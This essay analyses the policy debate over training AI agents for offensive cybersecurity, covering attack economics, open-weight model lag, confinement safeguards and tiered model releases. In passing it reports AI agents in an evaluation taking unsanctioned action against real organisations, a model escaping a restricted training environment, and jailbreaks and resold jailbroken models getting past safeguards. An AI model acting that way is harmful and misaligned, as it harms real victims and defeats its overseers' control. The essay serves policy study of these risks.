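A mediocre attack agent can still be profitable if each attempt is cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs on one AISI range cost roughly $42 each. At that price per attempt, a criminal who earns $4,200 from each victim breaks even with a 1% success rate. If the criminal instead pays a person $2,100 per attempt, breaking even takes a 50% success rate. The earnings and the wage are invented, and this calculation leaves out the cost of turning access into money and the risk of arrest.

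Zhuo and colleagues argue that filtering training data misses the main source of risk, which is general reasoning and coding ability. An agent with tools can also look up what its training left out. They add that further training can remove a model's refusals, and that output filters don't restrict someone who runs the model privately.

The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning in cyber ranges, where success is easy to grade because an exploit either works or fails. Developers would deliberately choose environments that teach offensive skill, which Moonshot tried to remove.

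### Do attackers gain the skill anyway?

Zhuo and colleagues addressed the objection that criminals would avoid unreliable AI tools. They argued that attackers adopt automation quickly once it cuts costs, even if it often fails, and they were right. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers run ready-made hacking frameworks (harnesses for offensive work) on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

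The NCSC's findings also support the other side of the argument. None of the exploited weaknesses was new, the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now. A failed attempt is therefore worse for the attacker than Zhuo and colleagues assume, since it may alert the victim.

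These attackers have gained speed and persistence at low cost, as expected from the economic argument, but not necessarily the ability to develop advanced exploits. A commentary on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, makes a similar distinction. It describes free open-weight models as extremely useful for orchestrating attacks, but cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5 was weaker than the frontier models of its time at discovering and exploiting flaws.

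Open models gain the more advanced skill later. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. But GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that the skill's spread to open models is inevitable, because its developer, Z.ai, deliberately trained it to find flaws. If Z.ai had left out that training, attackers might have waited longer for an open model as good.

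The value of such a delay depends on how defenders use it. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At that rate, six months is useful to defenders. It does little for an organisation that never installs the patches, and AI-assisted attackers are currently succeeding against organisations that neglect basic security.

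### Would finding and repairing flaws be enough?

Basic security measures would work against much of the activity the NCSC describes. A company doesn't need an offensive agent to delete a forgotten key or put a password on an exposed interface.

Attack skill helps defenders when they have more flaws than they can fix. Suppose a team receives 100 reports a month and has time to repair 60, but attackers could exploit only ten of the 100. If the team picks at random, it will leave about four of those ten open. An agent that can test which flaws are exploitable would let the team fix all ten first. Finding more flaws would not help this team. The claim that defenders must predict attacks is therefore best read as a claim about choosing which flaws to fix first. The agent still has to be about as good as the attackers, because its failure to exploit a flaw doesn't prove that nobody else can.

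That argument supports having an offensive model, but defenders may not need to train one specially. In February, Zhuo and colleagues listed the best published scores as 55% on Cybench and 28.9% on CyberGym, and described agents trained to find unknown flaws as underexplored. By April, Mythos Preview had far surpassed both scores, and Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to hack. When they argue against filtering, Zhuo and colleagues say that offensive skill comes mainly from general ability. If so, defenders can also get most of that skill from general models. Dedicated practice may still add to it, as it did for the small models in Zhuo's earlier work.

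A better attacker would not remove every bottleneck either. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker can try again after a failed attempt, whereas an automatic repair that goes wrong might shut down a hospital's records system.

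### The safeguards Zhuo and colleagues propose

The paper proposes three safeguards. Developers would test each version of an offensive agent and assign it a release tier that determines where it may run. They would confine the agent to audited cyber ranges with no route to the public internet, minimal permissions and tamper-evident logs. Finally, they would turn its findings into patches and tests, and use them to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. Only these defensive agents would be safe to release widely.

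The confinement is sensible, but two incidents in 2026 raise concerns about it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July, agents in one of its own cyber evaluations took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given them open internet access, which the proposal rules out, so the incident doesn't show that a sealed range would fail. The escape of an OpenAI model in September is more worrying, because that model was in a restricted training environment.

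The defence-only agents are the weakest part of the plan, because GLM-5.3 became much better at exploits after practice at finding flaws. An agent trained to diagnose thousands of exploitable flaws might also learn to exploit them, even if its developer only wanted it to write patches. Zhuo and colleagues call such agents safe to release but don't report testing whether their exploit skill stays low.

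Zhuo and colleagues reject access controls as a general defence because gated models can leak, yet they rely on gating for a model built to attack. They could fairly answer that an agent in one laboratory is easier to guard than a product with millions of users. But defensive tools do spread, and the NCSC notes that criminals now use frameworks originally built for red teaming (authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences).

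### One model in two forms

Anthropic leaves the skill in the model and limits who can use it. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released in November are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security work must apply through a verification programme.

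When Fable's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, most Claude applications pass it to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Approved defenders get a model that scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, up from 78.3% for the previous Mythos. Filtering the training data could have given them a less skilled model.

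The arrangement also inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively when it first released a model in two forms, in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests.

Safeguards have also failed at least once. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls, and that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that monitors its accounts should notice the failed attempts, so monitoring matters as much as the classifier.

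Criminals look for ways round such controls. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quoted an expert who thought hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT because open models take more expertise and computing power to run. Underground markets were selling jailbroken versions of frontier models. The NCSC's November account cites both open models and resold access but doesn't give each one's share of the rise, so it can't show how much perfect control of closed models would achieve. Still, a developer that discovers a reseller can close the accounts and improve its filters.

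A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do either, and it can't offer the model in two forms. Anyone who downloads the files gets all of the skill. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as advance notice of when frontier skills will become available without protections. For open-weight models, the realistic options are to leave out some of the skill, as Moonshot did, or to delay publication. Anthropic's method is better for defenders, but only while the weights stay secret.

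### How companies weigh the benefit to defenders

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), also from February, describes how members decide when a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. Most of their thresholds concern either substantial help to people with little expertise or attacks that run from start to finish without a human. The Forum says companies must also consider the benefit to defenders but gives no formula for doing so.

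The individual thresholds show how differently companies can make the comparison:

- Amazon counts the help a model gives beyond what other public tools and research already provide.
- One of Meta's thresholds asks whether a model can find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders find and patch them.
- OpenAI's "High" threshold asks whether a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, with no explicit allowance for defenders.

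Amazon's approach measures what one more release adds, which is often the relevant question. But each stronger public model raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add a great deal even if each one adds little. Moonshot's rule of staying behind closed models has the same weakness.

Eight months before Moonshot published its comparison, the Forum described methods that remove a capability from a model as largely experimental and not widely used against cyber risks. It also acknowledges that restricted access has weaknesses. Applicants can fake credentials, trusted organisations can employ untrustworthy people, and manual vetting is hard to scale. Strict requirements may also shut out small organisations that can't afford the paperwork.

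### Which disagreements are about facts

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Nobody has measured how much it would delay attackers if all open-weight developers filtered out security tasks. It is also unknown whether an agent that can exploit flaws protects software better than one that only finds and repairs them. Researchers could give each agent to one of two similar teams, allow both teams the same repair time, and have independent testers count the flaws they can still exploit. A simpler experiment would measure a defence-only agent's exploit skill before and after its training.

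Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Imagine that an offensive training programme prevents 100 serious breaches a year at large companies but has a 2% chance each year of leaking and causing 3,000 breaches at small ones. On average, it prevents 40 more breaches a year than it causes. A small clinic could still reasonably object that it carries the risk while others get most of the protection, and that one disastrous year is worse than the average suggests. Zhuo and colleagues consider it prudent to prepare for stronger attackers before they appear, which amounts to judging that leaving defenders unprepared is worse than risking a leak. Someone who fears a leak more could accept all their evidence and still oppose the training.

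The Forum accepts that companies can't settle this on technical grounds, and says that policymakers, security experts and others should help decide which trade-offs are acceptable. For now, the companies make most of these decisions themselves. Anthropic chooses who qualifies for Mythos 5.2, and Moonshot chose what to remove from K3.1 Pro.
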